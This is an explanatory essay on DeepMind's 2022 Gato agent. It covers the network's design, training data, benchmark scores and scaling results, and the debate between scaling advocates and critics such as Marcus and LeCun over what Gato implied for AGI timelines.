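# How Gato was received in 2022, and what it did to forecasts of artificial general intelligence

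## What Gato was and what its paper reported

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented on 12 May 2022. It played Atari video games, wrote captions for photographs, held simple conversations and stacked plastic blocks with a real robot arm. Most AI systems of the time did only one of these things. Gato was a *generalist agent*, a single network with one set of weights that acts in many environments. A *specialist agent* handles one task or one family of tasks.

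*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described the Gato network and set off a public argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Readers drew different conclusions from the same few design choices and test scores. Some concluded that AGI now needed only larger versions of existing systems. Others replied that basic ideas were still missing, or that Gato had merely copied other programs.

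### Networks, tokens and scale

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, or weights. Gato has 1.18 billion of them. Training usually starts with random parameter values and adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

Gato is a *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer works on a sequence of *tokens*, small units of data such as a word or part of a word. Each of its layers (Gato has 24) updates every position with information from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on the content. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. To produce text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. The *context window* is the longest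 sequence of tokens the network can take in at once.

A network can learn to act in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning*, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In *imitation learning*, it trains on recordings of another player and learns to predict what that player did next, without trying actions itself. For simplicity, DeepMind trained Gato purely by imitation, though Reed and colleagues saw no reason in principle against adding reinforcement learning.

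The *scaling hypothesis* is the view that larger models trained on more data with more computing power keep gaining ability without new basic ideas. Much of the evidence for it came from language models, where researchers can measure a network's *loss*, roughly how badly it predicts the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted their losses with a formula:

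$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. They shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, respectively, with diminishing returns.

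The robotics researcher Irpan (2022) pointed out in *Do What I Mean* that loss falls predictably with size, but performance on particular tasks need not follow the same curve. The scaling hypothesis is also weaker than the *scale-alone claim*, which holds that scaling existing methods is enough to reach AGI, so someone can accept the scaling hypothesis and still reject the scale-alone claim.

### The season it appeared in

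Gato followed a few weeks of notable progress in scaling. In late March, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind introduced Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget because it trained on over four times as much text. Google's 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM followed in early April, and on some tasks it improved more than people had expected from the results of smaller models. The same month, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which generates images from written captions using the method described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022). At the end of April, DeepMind introduced Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter model built on Chinchilla. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) showed that the model could learn new image and video tasks from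 a few examples in its prompt.

In mid-April, before Flamingo and Gato were released, Irpan wrote that neither Chinchilla nor PaLM showed any sign of a ceiling, and that this was "not a good look for anyone claiming deep learning models are plateauing". The four earlier systems produced text or pictures but did not act in an environment. With Gato, DeepMind applied the language-model approach to action.

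### One sequence for everything

Gato's central technique is to turn every kind of data into the same kind of sequence. Text becomes whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word fragment. A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Joint angles and torques (the turning forces a robot applies at its joints) vary continuously, so Reed and colleagues compressed each value into the range from −1 to 1, sorted it into one of 1,024 equal bins and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small image-processing network turns each square into a list of numbers that takes one place in the sequence.

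A recorded game then reads as a long string: the tokens for what was on the screen, a separator, the tokens for what the player pressed, the next screen, and so on. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\mathcal{B}) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\left(s_l \mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $b$ runs over the sequences in a batch $\mathcal{B}$, and $s_l$ is the token at position $l$. The term $m(b,l)$ is a switch. It equals 1 where the token is text or a recorded action and 0 everywhere else, so the network earns nothing for guessing the next image or sensor reading. Gato therefore trained to predict what a player would do, and never directly what the world would do in response.

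To run the trained network, a program feeds it the current observation and samples action tokens one at a time until the action is complete. The program converts the tokens into a button press or motor command, sends that to the game or robot, appends the new observation to the sequence, and repeats the process.

Many tasks look alike at the start, so the DeepMind team helped the network distinguish them by prepending part of another episode of the same task to a quarter of the training sequences, instead of giving each task a label. Half of these excerpts came from the end of an episode, so they also gave the network an idea of the goal. The control scores below come from tests that, by default, opened with part of a successful demonstration of the task.

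Gato's context window held 1,024 tokens, which was short even in 2022. Clark noted in *Import AI 295* that the language model GPT-3 had started with 2,048, and was surprised that such a short window sufficed for a system of Gato's breadth. *Gato's Generalisation*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, estimated that the window held perhaps 50 frames of an Atari game. A useful demonstration of an unfamiliar task would not fit, so the team had to teach Gato new tasks by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on a small number of demonstrations.

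Gato's size was also a compromise. PaLM had more than 450 times as many parameters. The robot arm runs at 20 steps a second, and a larger network takes longer to compute each action, so Reed and colleagues chose the scale that still allowed real-time control. They expected better hardware to allow larger models. Training took about four days on a 16-by-16 array of Google's TPU v3 chips. The batch size and number of steps in the paper imply roughly 520 billion tokens, or about 440 per parameter. The rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is about 20, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The comparison is loose, because the rule comes from text and many of Gato's tokens were observations it never had to predict. But it suggests that Gato was a small network trained for a long time, and that most of its room for growth was in its size.

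### What it trained on

Of the 604 tasks, 596 are control tasks, in which an agent acts in a game, simulation or robot workspace. The other eight are datasets of text or of images with text. The table groups the tasks by their share of an average training batch.

| Training data | Tasks | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, two sets | 79 | 19.5% |
| DM Control Suite and variants (simulated bodies with joints) | 110 | 17.8% |
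| DM Lab (3D worlds seen in first person) | 254 | 9.4% |
| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9.1% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 9.0% |
| Modular RL (simulated bodies of varying shape) | 38 | 8.2% |
| Procgen (games with generated levels) | 16 | 5.3% |
| Other control tasks, including block stacking | 8 | 7.0% |
| Images with text | 7 | 8.0% |
| Text alone | 1 | 6.7% |

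Control data made up about 85% of Gato's training mix, and plain text less than 7%. The count of 604 tasks slightly overstates their variety, since 254 of them are levels of a single environment, DM Lab.

Most of the control data came from other AI systems. DeepMind recorded the observations, actions and rewards of specialist reinforcement learning agents as they trained in each simulated environment. These agents were at or near the best then available. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only the episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return, so that Gato trained mostly on competent play. The real-robot data, about 15,700 episodes, came from an earlier block-stacking agent. Some of the image data, including 43 million web pages with their pictures, came from collections DeepMind had assembled for Flamingo.

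### The scores

The most quoted result is that Gato passed half the expert score on over 450 of its 604 tasks. On this scale, 0% is the score of a policy that acts at random, and 100% is the best average that the task's specialist sustained over a long run of episodes. The team ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and averaged the scores. The text and image datasets have no such expert, so the count is out of about 596 tasks, or roughly three in four. Gato had trained on all of these tasks, so the figure measures how much skill from hundreds of specialists fits into one modest network. It doesn't measure performance on new tasks, which the paper tested separately on four tasks held back from training.

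Gato's performance varied a good deal between domains. In BabyAI, it scored over 80% on nearly all levels and 75% on the hardest, where two published systems trained on that level alone had scored 77% and 90%. It scored over 50% on 44 of the 45 Meta-World tasks but on only 21 of the 30 standard Control Suite tasks.

For Atari, the paper also compares Gato with an average human player. Gato matched or beat the human score in 23 of 51 games and more than doubled it in 11. But the revised version of *A Generalist Agent*, from November 2022, puts Gato's average across these games at only 30.9% of the expert score, which was set by the specialist agents it learned from. Those specialists far outplay people in many of the games, so Gato could beat the average human and still fall well short of them. A separate network that DeepMind trained on Atari alone also did better than Gato.

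The robot test was harder in one respect, because it used block shapes absent from the training data. A Sawyer arm had 20 seconds to stack a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one. Over 200 attempts with each of five sets of blocks, Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time on average. The published baseline, an imitation learner built only for this task, had succeeded 49% of the time. The standard error on Gato's average alone is about 1.5 percentage points, so the result is best read as a tie. That is still respectable, because the real robot accounted for little more than 1% of Gato's training. Gato's success rate ranged from 24.5% on the hardest set of blocks to 76.5% on the easiest.

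Gato was weakest at language. Reed and colleagues called its dialogue and captioning "rudimentary" and gave samples of both instead of scores. They printed the captions without selection. Gato's three captions for one picture described a man with a kite between his teeth at a building site, a large truck on a road, and a parked truck decorated with a kite. They picked the dialogues by hand, but still wrote that the replies were often superficial or factually incorrect. Gato correctly named the capital of France, but when asked for a poem it replied that it didn't know exactly what to write. Reed and colleagues thought more scale would probably help. Gato was a fairly small model trained on little text, so its poor conversation was to be expected and is weak evidence about what a larger model could do.

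### What the authors claimed about scale

Reed and colleagues hypothesized that one can train an agent that is generally capable on a large number of tasks, and that such an agent can adapt, with little extra data, to succeed at even more. They proposed to build it by scaling up data, computing power and parameters while continually broadening the range of training tasks. They did not expect any agent to excel at every imaginable control task, especially those far outside its training data. Their evidence on scale was a comparison of three model sizes, of which Gato was the largest.

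The paper concludes that performance on all tasks, including dialogue, "will increase with scale in parameters, data and compute", and that more work on the same basic approach can produce "a useful general-purpose agent". This forecast sets no date and does not mention human-level ability. AGI comes up in the paper's discussion of risks, which says that making it safe may become harder once agents operate in many different bodies. Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior authors, went further and used Gato to argue in public that the road to AGI was now "all about scale", according to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

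## The case that only scale remained

On 13 May, the day after Gato's release, the columnist Tristan Greene argued in The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI* (2022) that Gato resembled a games console with 600 games stored on it. He saw Gato as a bundle of narrow skills, unable to learn anything new without further training, and doubted that AGI would arrive within our lifetimes. De Freitas replied to him on Twitter the next day with a short thread, which The Next Web transcribed. The thread began: "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

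### What de Freitas claimed

The "game" was apparently the search for the basic ideas behind AGI. De Freitas thought that researchers had found them and now had to enlarge and improve what they had. He gave no date. *'The Game is Over'* (Cuthbertson, 2022) reported the thread under a headline saying DeepMind was on the verge of human-level AI. But when asked in the same thread how far Gato was from passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, de Freitas answered, "Far still." This is consistent with his claim, since the remaining work could still take a long time. Not everyone at DeepMind shared his view. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind*, his colleague Murray Shanahan allowed that scaling might be enough but saw little sign of it in Gato.

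De Freitas then said the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer, more efficient with computing power and faster at sampling. He also listed smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of data, such as sound or video) and "INNOVATIVE DATA". The last item was "on/offline", which probably means learning from an agent's own trial and error as well as from recordings.

Most of these items correspond to a limit the Gato team had run into. More efficient computation and faster sampling would let a larger network keep up with the robot arm. Smarter memory would make up for Gato's short context window. A transformer compares each position with all the earlier ones, so doubling the window roughly quadruples that computation. De Freitas named S4, a type of network introduced in 2021, as one possible remedy. It keeps a compact running summary of the sequence and handles long inputs much better. *A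 Generalist Agent* acknowledges that no web-sized collection of recorded actions exists. Reed and colleagues hoped to train on online video instead, which shows what happened but not which buttons the player pressed.

The scaling view has a good deal of force because Gato's known weaknesses had plausible causes, most of them quantities that engineers could increase. PaLM, a far larger transformer, already handled language well, and Flamingo handled images well. There was no obvious barrier to combining these abilities in one larger network, which Reed and colleagues named as future work. Nobody had yet tried it, so it was early to conclude that something other than scale was missing.

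Safety fits the list least well, because making a model bigger does not make it safer. De Freitas told other researchers on Twitter that safety was "probably the biggest challenge we face". This doesn't contradict his claim about capability, since an unsafe system could still match human ability, but it does make "the game is over" a poor description of the work left to do.

### Whether this is still a scale-alone claim

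De Freitas's opening words fit the claim that only scale remained, but his list goes beyond existing methods. S4 is a different kind of network from a transformer, and people had to invent it. Learning to act from video requires a way to work out the missing actions. Adding trial and error changes how the network learns. De Freitas wrote that research on such problems "is needed". Even Marcus, his best-known critic, granted in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* that De Freitas knew size alone would not be enough.

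De Freitas reconciled the two by calling everything on the list a "scaling challenge". But almost any invention that improves AI lets a model make better use of data or computing power. If all such inventions count as scaling, it's hard to see what could count against the claim.

De Freitas had written that Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, "is right", without saying about what. Futurism took this as a reference to Sutskever's remark that some networks may be slightly conscious, but the thread does not mention consciousness, and scaling seems the likelier subject. Sutskever later had the same difficulty saying what counts as scaling. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, what the field was now scaling. Sutskever replied that if someone finds a whole new way of training models, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether that is scaling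 or just a use of resources. He also thought that the "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research.

A narrower version of de Freitas's claim is more useful because it could turn out false. In this version, AGI will come from neural networks that learn from data, with whatever improvements in memory and training they need, and nobody will have to build in a theory of how minds work. This is roughly what remains of his claim if one takes the list seriously and discounts the slogan.

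### Symbols and the bitter lesson

De Freitas most wanted to exclude theory about symbols. A symbolic program stores knowledge as explicit items and rules, much as algebra uses letters and rules for rearranging them. Some researchers, including Marcus, think neural networks need this kind of machinery. De Freitas wrote that research on memory was needed but "philosophy about symbols" was not. He thought symbols were tools in the world and that large networks had no trouble creating and using them.

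The idea is reasonable. Written numbers and musical notation exist outside the head, and children learn them through practice. A network might learn them the same way, without a special component for symbols. But de Freitas based the claim on general confidence in large networks. He cited no experiment, and Gato, which conversed poorly, was a weak test of it.

De Freitas also appealed to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, mainly because computation keeps getting much cheaper. A researcher who builds in expert knowledge gets a quick improvement that then levels off, while a general method keeps gaining from each new generation of hardware. In Sutton's examples, massive search beat carefully encoded chess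 knowledge in 1997, and search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built models of words and the vocal tract, and learned networks replaced hand-designed features in computer vision.

Sutton found the lesson bitter because researchers had to watch their favoured methods lose. De Freitas called it sweet, and said he had learned it a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Sutton also warned against building simple ideas about the contents of minds into AI systems, such as ideas about how minds represent space or objects. De Freitas applied the same advice when he dismissed philosophy about symbols.

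Sutton's history is a good reason to bet on general methods over hand-built knowledge, but a weaker reason to think that the general methods of 2022 were sufficient. Researchers first had to find the methods that won in chess, Go and speech. Sutton wanted them to keep looking for better ways to discover structure in the world, and his argument leaves open how many more ideas they need.

Gato is also an awkward example of the bitter lesson. Sutton wanted agents that make discoveries, not agents that contain ours. Gato mostly imitated other programs, so it contained more discoveries by machines than by humans, but it made none of its own. When Patel raised a similar issue about language models in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, Sutton said that they use massive computation but also include a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them,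 which would be another instance of the lesson.

### Many tasks without special engineering

Within days of Gato's release, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and early advocate of the scaling hypothesis, made a separate and more technical argument about a problem that had once looked fundamental. A network that learns several tasks can get worse at each of them, because the adjustments that help with one task undo what it learned for another. Gwern recalled that this had happened even within Atari, where games share a screen and a joystick. Less than four years before Gato, getting one network to play 57 Atari games at a mediocre level had taken careful engineering and counted as a triumph.

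That engineering was a technique called PopArt. Atari games award points on very different scales, so a network that learns from reward tends to concentrate on the games with big scores. PopArt rescales the rewards so that every game has a similar influence on learning. DeepMind used no such technique for Gato. It trained one ordinary transformer on Atari, 3D mazes, robot arms, captions and web text all at once, and the resulting network was competent at most of the control tasks.

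Gwern drew two conclusions from Gato. Learning many tasks at once appeared to be another thing that becomes easy with enough scale, and scaling had worked again where it could have failed. Many technologies improve for a while and then stall, but each time a larger or broader network works, it becomes a little less likely that scaling will stall soon. This is a better argument than the slogan about the game being over, because it identifies a specific obstacle and a result that bears on it.

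The comparison with PopArt is not fair, though, because the earlier networks learned from reward, through trial and error. Gato learned to predict recorded actions, so every task had the same objective and differences in scoring hardly mattered. Specialist agents had already solved the games separately. Gato showed that one network can imitate many skilled players without special engineering, which is easier than learning all the games from scratch. Its network was also large for control tasks. With 1.18 billion parameters, it could in principle have devoted 100 million to each of ten domains and shared very little between them. Some engineering also remained, since the team filtered out weak episodes and adjusted the weight of each dataset by hand.

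Sharing one network across tasks also seems to have hurt Gato's performance. Reed and colleagues trained a second network of the same size on the 51 standard Atari games alone. It beat the average human in 44 of them, against 23 for Gato. In the other seven, the specialist agents that produced the training data were also below the human average. The team took this as a hint that a larger Gato would do better, which is plausible if Gato lacked capacity or got too little practice on Atari, a fifth of its training mix. Although interference between tasks looked manageable in Gato, the comparison can't rule it out as a lasting cause of the gap.

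### "Sub-human-level AGI"

Other readers asked whether Gato was already a form of AGI. One pointed to its scores on over 450 tasks and asked if the label was fair, provided it didn't mean superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, answered, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI."

Kokotajlo was separating how many different tasks a system can do from how well it does them. The usual definition of AGI combines the two, which is why the phrase contradicts itself if taken literally. In his sense, a system could be broad but mediocre, then improve as it grows. This usage supports the scaling view because it implies that the qualitative step is over and only performance has to improve. Kokotajlo did not find Gato especially surprising. He thought past progress should have led people to expect roughly this result, and that they should already have been worried.

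The exchange prompted a longer essay that presented Gato as the dawn of early AGI. Its author wrote it in a hurry at a workshop on AI timelines, stated low confidence in it and asked readers for corrections. The essay defined subhuman AGI as AI that performs a wide range of tasks only modestly worse than a typical person. It argued that Gato qualified when judged against other AI systems, and emphasized how little optimization this had taken. The author reasoned that if a small language-model design could control a robot with so few changes, a version tuned for the purpose might do far more. The author expected Gato's successors to share the erratic failures of language models, but still concluded that AGI could be very near.

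The argument depends on how well the scores measure generality. Gato's 50% threshold is relative to specialist programs, which is a different standard from "modestly below typical human performance". Gato scored below the human average in most of the standard Atari games, and its language was far below any adult's. The essay also relied on a result in which Gato matched an expert at stacking unfamiliar blocks after only ten demonstrations. That expert had never trained on those block shapes, whereas the demonstrations gave Gato practice with them. The result therefore shows that Gato could adapt quickly within a familiar kind of task, but it is weaker evidence that Gato could learn new kinds.

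### Three sizes of Gato

The most direct evidence about scale in the Gato paper is a comparison of networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. The team scored each network on every control task as a percentage of the expert's result, then averaged the scores within each domain and across domains, so that a domain with one task counted as much as one with 254. After training on the same amount of data, the larger networks did clearly better.

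This supports the modest conclusion that, over a 15-fold range of sizes, larger networks learned more of the skill in the recordings, and performance was still improving at the largest size. The result was informative because scaling might have worked differently for actions than for text.

Gato's scaling results do not support a precise forecast. The Decoder described the average score as rising linearly with the number of parameters, but Reed and colleagues claimed only a consistent improvement. Three model sizes are too few to tell a linear rise from one that is levelling off. A linear rise could not continue for long in any case, because the score is a percentage of what Gato's teachers achieved, and a model trained to imitate them is unlikely to do much better than they did.

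The average also leaves out much of what the argument about AGI needs:

- All the tasks in it were in the training data, so it measures how well a network retains and reproduces skills. A network could improve at this without becoming better at unfamiliar tasks.
- It covers control tasks only. The paper's prediction that dialogue would improve with scale therefore rests on earlier work with language models.
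- An average can rise while some of the domains in it stand still.
- The team varied the number of parameters and held the data fixed. At equal data, a network 15 times as large also uses about 15 times the computing power, so the comparison doesn't reveal the best way to spend a given budget.

Another experiment in the paper suggests a further reason for the improvement. The team trained a network of the smallest size, 79 million parameters, on only the 50 Meta-World tasks, and it succeeded 96.6% of the time, so a small network was enough for simulated arm tasks when it had nothing else to learn. Part of what Gato gained from its size may have been room to learn more domains, rather than much greater skill in any one of them.

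The team did find some benefit from size beyond the tasks in the training data. They gave the three networks a limited number of demonstrations of simulated block stacking with new shapes. The larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations, and the smallest did clearly worse. The middle one got worse after training on a single episode, probably because it fitted that episode too closely. This is closer to the evidence de Freitas needed, but it covers only new shapes in one familiar task. Neither comparison shows what would happen at 100 times Gato's size.

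### What a much larger Gato would have needed

Google could have afforded to train a much larger Gato. Gato's final training run used 256 chips for four days, or 24,576 chip-hours, which would cost about $49,000 at the rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, trial runs and the cost of training the specialist agents, which may have been much larger. Google had just used about 8.4 million chip-hours on newer chips to train PaLM. A commentator in 2022 estimated that this cost more than $11 million, over 200 times the price of Gato's run.

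A rough calculation gives the size of Gato that PaLM's budget could have paid for. Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The Chinchilla rule of thumb sets $D \approx 20N$. Substituting this gives

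$$C \approx 120N^2, \qquad N \approx \sqrt{\frac{2.5 \times 10^{24}}{120}} \approx 1.45 \times 10^{11}$$

That is a model of roughly 145 billion parameters, about 120 times the size of Gato. The same commentator got a similar figure, 106 times. The model would need about 2.9 trillion training tokens.

The 20-to-1 ratio comes from text models, though, and Gato's own ratio was about 440. Nobody had shown that Gato needed so many tokens, but keeping its ratio changes the answer a lot:

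| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 1.18 billion | 0.52 trillion | 3.7 × 10²¹ |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Larger Gato, 20 tokens per parameter | 145 billion | 2.9 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Larger Gato, 440 tokens per parameter | 31 billion | 14 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On either assumption, data would have been a serious constraint. Gato's control recordings came to about 1.5 trillion tokens. If the larger model had kept the same training mix, about 2.5 trillion of its 2.9 trillion tokens would have had to be control data. The variety of the existing recordings was also limited, since about 1.1 trillion tokens came from randomized versions of the simulated bodies in the DM Control Suite, while all 79 Atari games supplied under 2 billion. Because Atari made up almost a fifth of training, Gato must have gone through its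 Atari recordings more than 50 times on average.

DeepMind could easily have produced more recordings of the same games by running the specialists again. Reed and colleagues considered this an advantage over web data, because the supply is large and the quality high. But a wider range of skills would have required new environments and, with this method, a new specialist for most of them. A network of 145 billion parameters would also have been far too slow to control the robot on the hardware of the time. DeepMind could have afforded a much larger Gato in 2022, but using one to control a robot in real time would have required progress on the memory, speed and data problems that de Freitas had listed.

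## The case that basic ideas were still missing

De Freitas's best-known critics accepted that a larger Gato would do better, but they doubted, for different reasons, that it would reach AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought large networks lacked a basic ability that people have. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had helped invent modern neural networks and still believed in them, but he thought nobody had found a way for them to learn how the world works. Murray Shanahan, de Freitas's colleague at DeepMind, thought scaling might be enough but that Gato was poor evidence for it.

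### Marcus and the errors of 1988

Marcus wrote his reply the morning he saw de Freitas's thread. He used the name "Alt Intelligence" for research that relies on huge amounts of data, much of it recorded human behaviour, instead of trying to understand how intelligence works. He considered the approach legitimate to try, but he objected to the confidence that it would be enough, and to the contempt for psychology, linguistics and philosophy that he thought came with it.

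Marcus's evidence was a pattern of mistakes. DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but it failed on "a red cube on top of a blue cube", which an earlier model handled better. Flamingo answered questions about photographs without understanding them, and Shanahan himself had published some of these answers. Gato showed the same mixture of brilliance and nonsense. Marcus granted that people make errors too, but said they don't make errors like these. He wrote that if one of his children routinely made such errors, he would take the child to a neurologist.

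The cube example shows a failure of *compositionality*, the ability to work out what a whole means from its parts and their arrangement. Someone who understands "a red cube on a blue cube" also understands "a blue cube on a red cube". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought depends on this ability and that nothing in the neural networks of the time guaranteed it. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince raised related problems the same year. Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, held that the typical failures had not changed since.

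Fodor and Pylyshyn did allow, however, that a neural network might implement a system of symbols, roughly as a computer chip implements a program (*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, 2025). A large network that learned to handle symbols would therefore fit their theory. The 2025 paper argues that networks still hadn't done this in a human-like way. Their 1988 argument is a reason to look for such failures, but it doesn't show that larger networks must have them.

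Marcus also objected to de Freitas's use of Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. He thought Sutton was nearly right about the past but that it was "sheer inductive folly" to expect a method that had solved a few problems to solve every problem. He added that most of the world's software still consists of knowledge that people wrote down. That is a weak reply, because Sutton was writing about AI research, not software in general. His stronger evidence was Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature that can learn to reformat a column from a single example, using classical programming techniques and no large dataset.

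He wanted AI to borrow from the study of human and animal minds, especially how people reason about the physical world and acquire language. He didn't want to replicate the brain, with its poor memory and biases, and noted that the Wright brothers learned from birds without mimicking them. In practice he favoured *hybrid* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from the errors alone, which could equally come from a poor training method or too little data.

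### LeCun and the unknown number of concepts

On 17 May LeCun posted a numbered list of what he called obvious facts, which *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduced in full. His first point was that there is no such thing as AGI, because even humans are specialized. He preferred the term "human-level AI" and thought it might be a useful goal. This point is mainly about the word, since AGI in the usual sense only has to match people.

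The other points formed an argument that the field was making some progress towards human-level AI but still lacked some fundamental concepts. Scaling helped and was necessary, but was not sufficient without them. A few of these concepts might be "around the corner", but researchers could see only the most obvious gaps and did not know how many others there were, so nobody could predict how long the work would take.

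LeCun then listed what machines still had to learn. They should learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, and predict how their own actions would change it. They should plan over long periods by breaking large tasks into smaller ones, and cope with a world that is only partly predictable. All of this had to be compatible with gradient-based learning, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments.

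Gato illustrates LeCun's complaint. It was trained to predict a player's actions but not, directly, their results, which an agent needs to predict to compare plans before acting. DeepMind could have added those predictions, but LeCun wanted a system that could do something harder and make long-term predictions in abstract terms. For instance, it would predict that a falling cup will break without having to guess where each fragment will land. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (June 2022), he proposed a design built around a "world model" that would make such predictions.

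LeCun's conclusion about dates is too strong. Not knowing how many ideas are missing justifies a wide range of dates, but people can still assign probabilities across that range. His conclusion is also in tension with his own remark that the solution was "not just around the corner". He could defend that remark by saying that the known gaps alone would take years to close, but that is itself a rough forecast.

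### Shanahan's narrower doubt

Shanahan's position was the most cautious of the three. "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," he wrote, according to The Decoder, adding that DeepMind was thankfully "working in multiple directions". Marcus quoted with approval his remark that he saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalization. But Shanahan was commenting only on the evidence from Gato, and his view was compatible with betting on scaling, while Marcus thought the whole strategy was probably wrong.

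His judgement of the evidence was sound. Generalization is how well a system handles tasks it has not seen, and DeepMind compared its three model sizes almost entirely on familiar tasks. A much larger Gato might have generalized well, but the paper gave little reason to expect it.

### Built-in symbols or learned ones

Marcus and LeCun agreed that scaling alone would not be enough, but they spent part of that summer arguing about what to add. In June, Browning and LeCun framed the question in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* as whether people must build symbol manipulation into a machine or the machine can learn it. Training by small adjustments works only if a slight change inside the system produces a slight change in its output. A module of strict rules usually doesn't meet this condition, so it is hard to train together with a network.

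Browning, a philosopher, and LeCun also suggested that most human thinking consists of imagining what might happen and choosing the best outcome, and that symbols such as words and maps are cultural inventions which people learn to use. On this view, a machine needs a good model of the world first and can learn symbols later. They took DALL-E 2's mistakes seriously. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, for example, it sometimes drew a pink beagle. But they pointed out that critics had announced the limits of neural networks several times since the 1960s, and that neural networks had overcome each supposed limit.

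Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, replied that he had never denied that machines might learn to use symbols, but thought it unlikely without the right starting point. Infants in his laboratory's experiments had picked up abstract patterns and applied them to new examples. LeCun's most famous invention, the convolutional network, has a helpful assumption about images built into its architecture. His new design had six built-in modules, one of them a fixed measure of the agent's discomfort. Marcus asked why LeCun would accept all this built-in structure but refuse to build in symbols.

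LeCun and Browning had no strong argument that symbols in particular must be learned. But the infant experiments don't settle whether machines could learn them. An infant has to learn from a few months of experience, while a network can train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Evolution may have built into infants something that a machine could learn from data.

Marcus also counted a neural network that learned to manipulate symbols as a hybrid of neural and symbolic approaches. This makes his position harder to refute. De Freitas had said that large networks have no trouble creating and using symbols. If De Freitas turned out to be right, Marcus could call such networks learned hybrids and cite them as support for his own view.

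The two critics' views were similar enough that Marcus accused LeCun of repeating him. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus (2022) listed seven parallels with his own earlier work, including the claim that deep learning is only one component of an intelligent system. He also recalled that LeCun had once dismissed the 2018 paper containing most of them as "mostly wrong". But the two recommended different research. According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with symbols, "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Researchers still pursue world models and neurosymbolic AI as separate approaches, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes.

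### Whether larger models removed the errors

The blogger Scott Alexander tested Marcus's argument in *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. He described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, Marcus or someone else finds simple tasks that it fails, a larger model then performs those tasks, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones.

Alexander gave the latest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had used against the language model GPT-2 in January 2020. It answered between five and seven of them correctly, depending on how strictly one marks. For example, it added one trophy to two and got three, where GPT-2 had got five. Alexander also tried similar questions in case OpenAI had added the answers by hand. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, including one where it had said that someone died after drinking cranberry juice with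 a spoonful of grape juice in it. The newer version scored four and a half out of six.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus passed on his collaborator Ernest Davis's objection that Alexander had tested only questions the older models got wrong, and so could not have noticed if the new one had become worse at others. Retesting only a model's failures can also make it look improved when it isn't, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A model that answers every question correctly half the time will get about half of its earlier failures right when asked again. When Davis reran the full set of questions that he and Marcus had used to test GPT-3, he found a much smaller improvement, with some answers worse than before.

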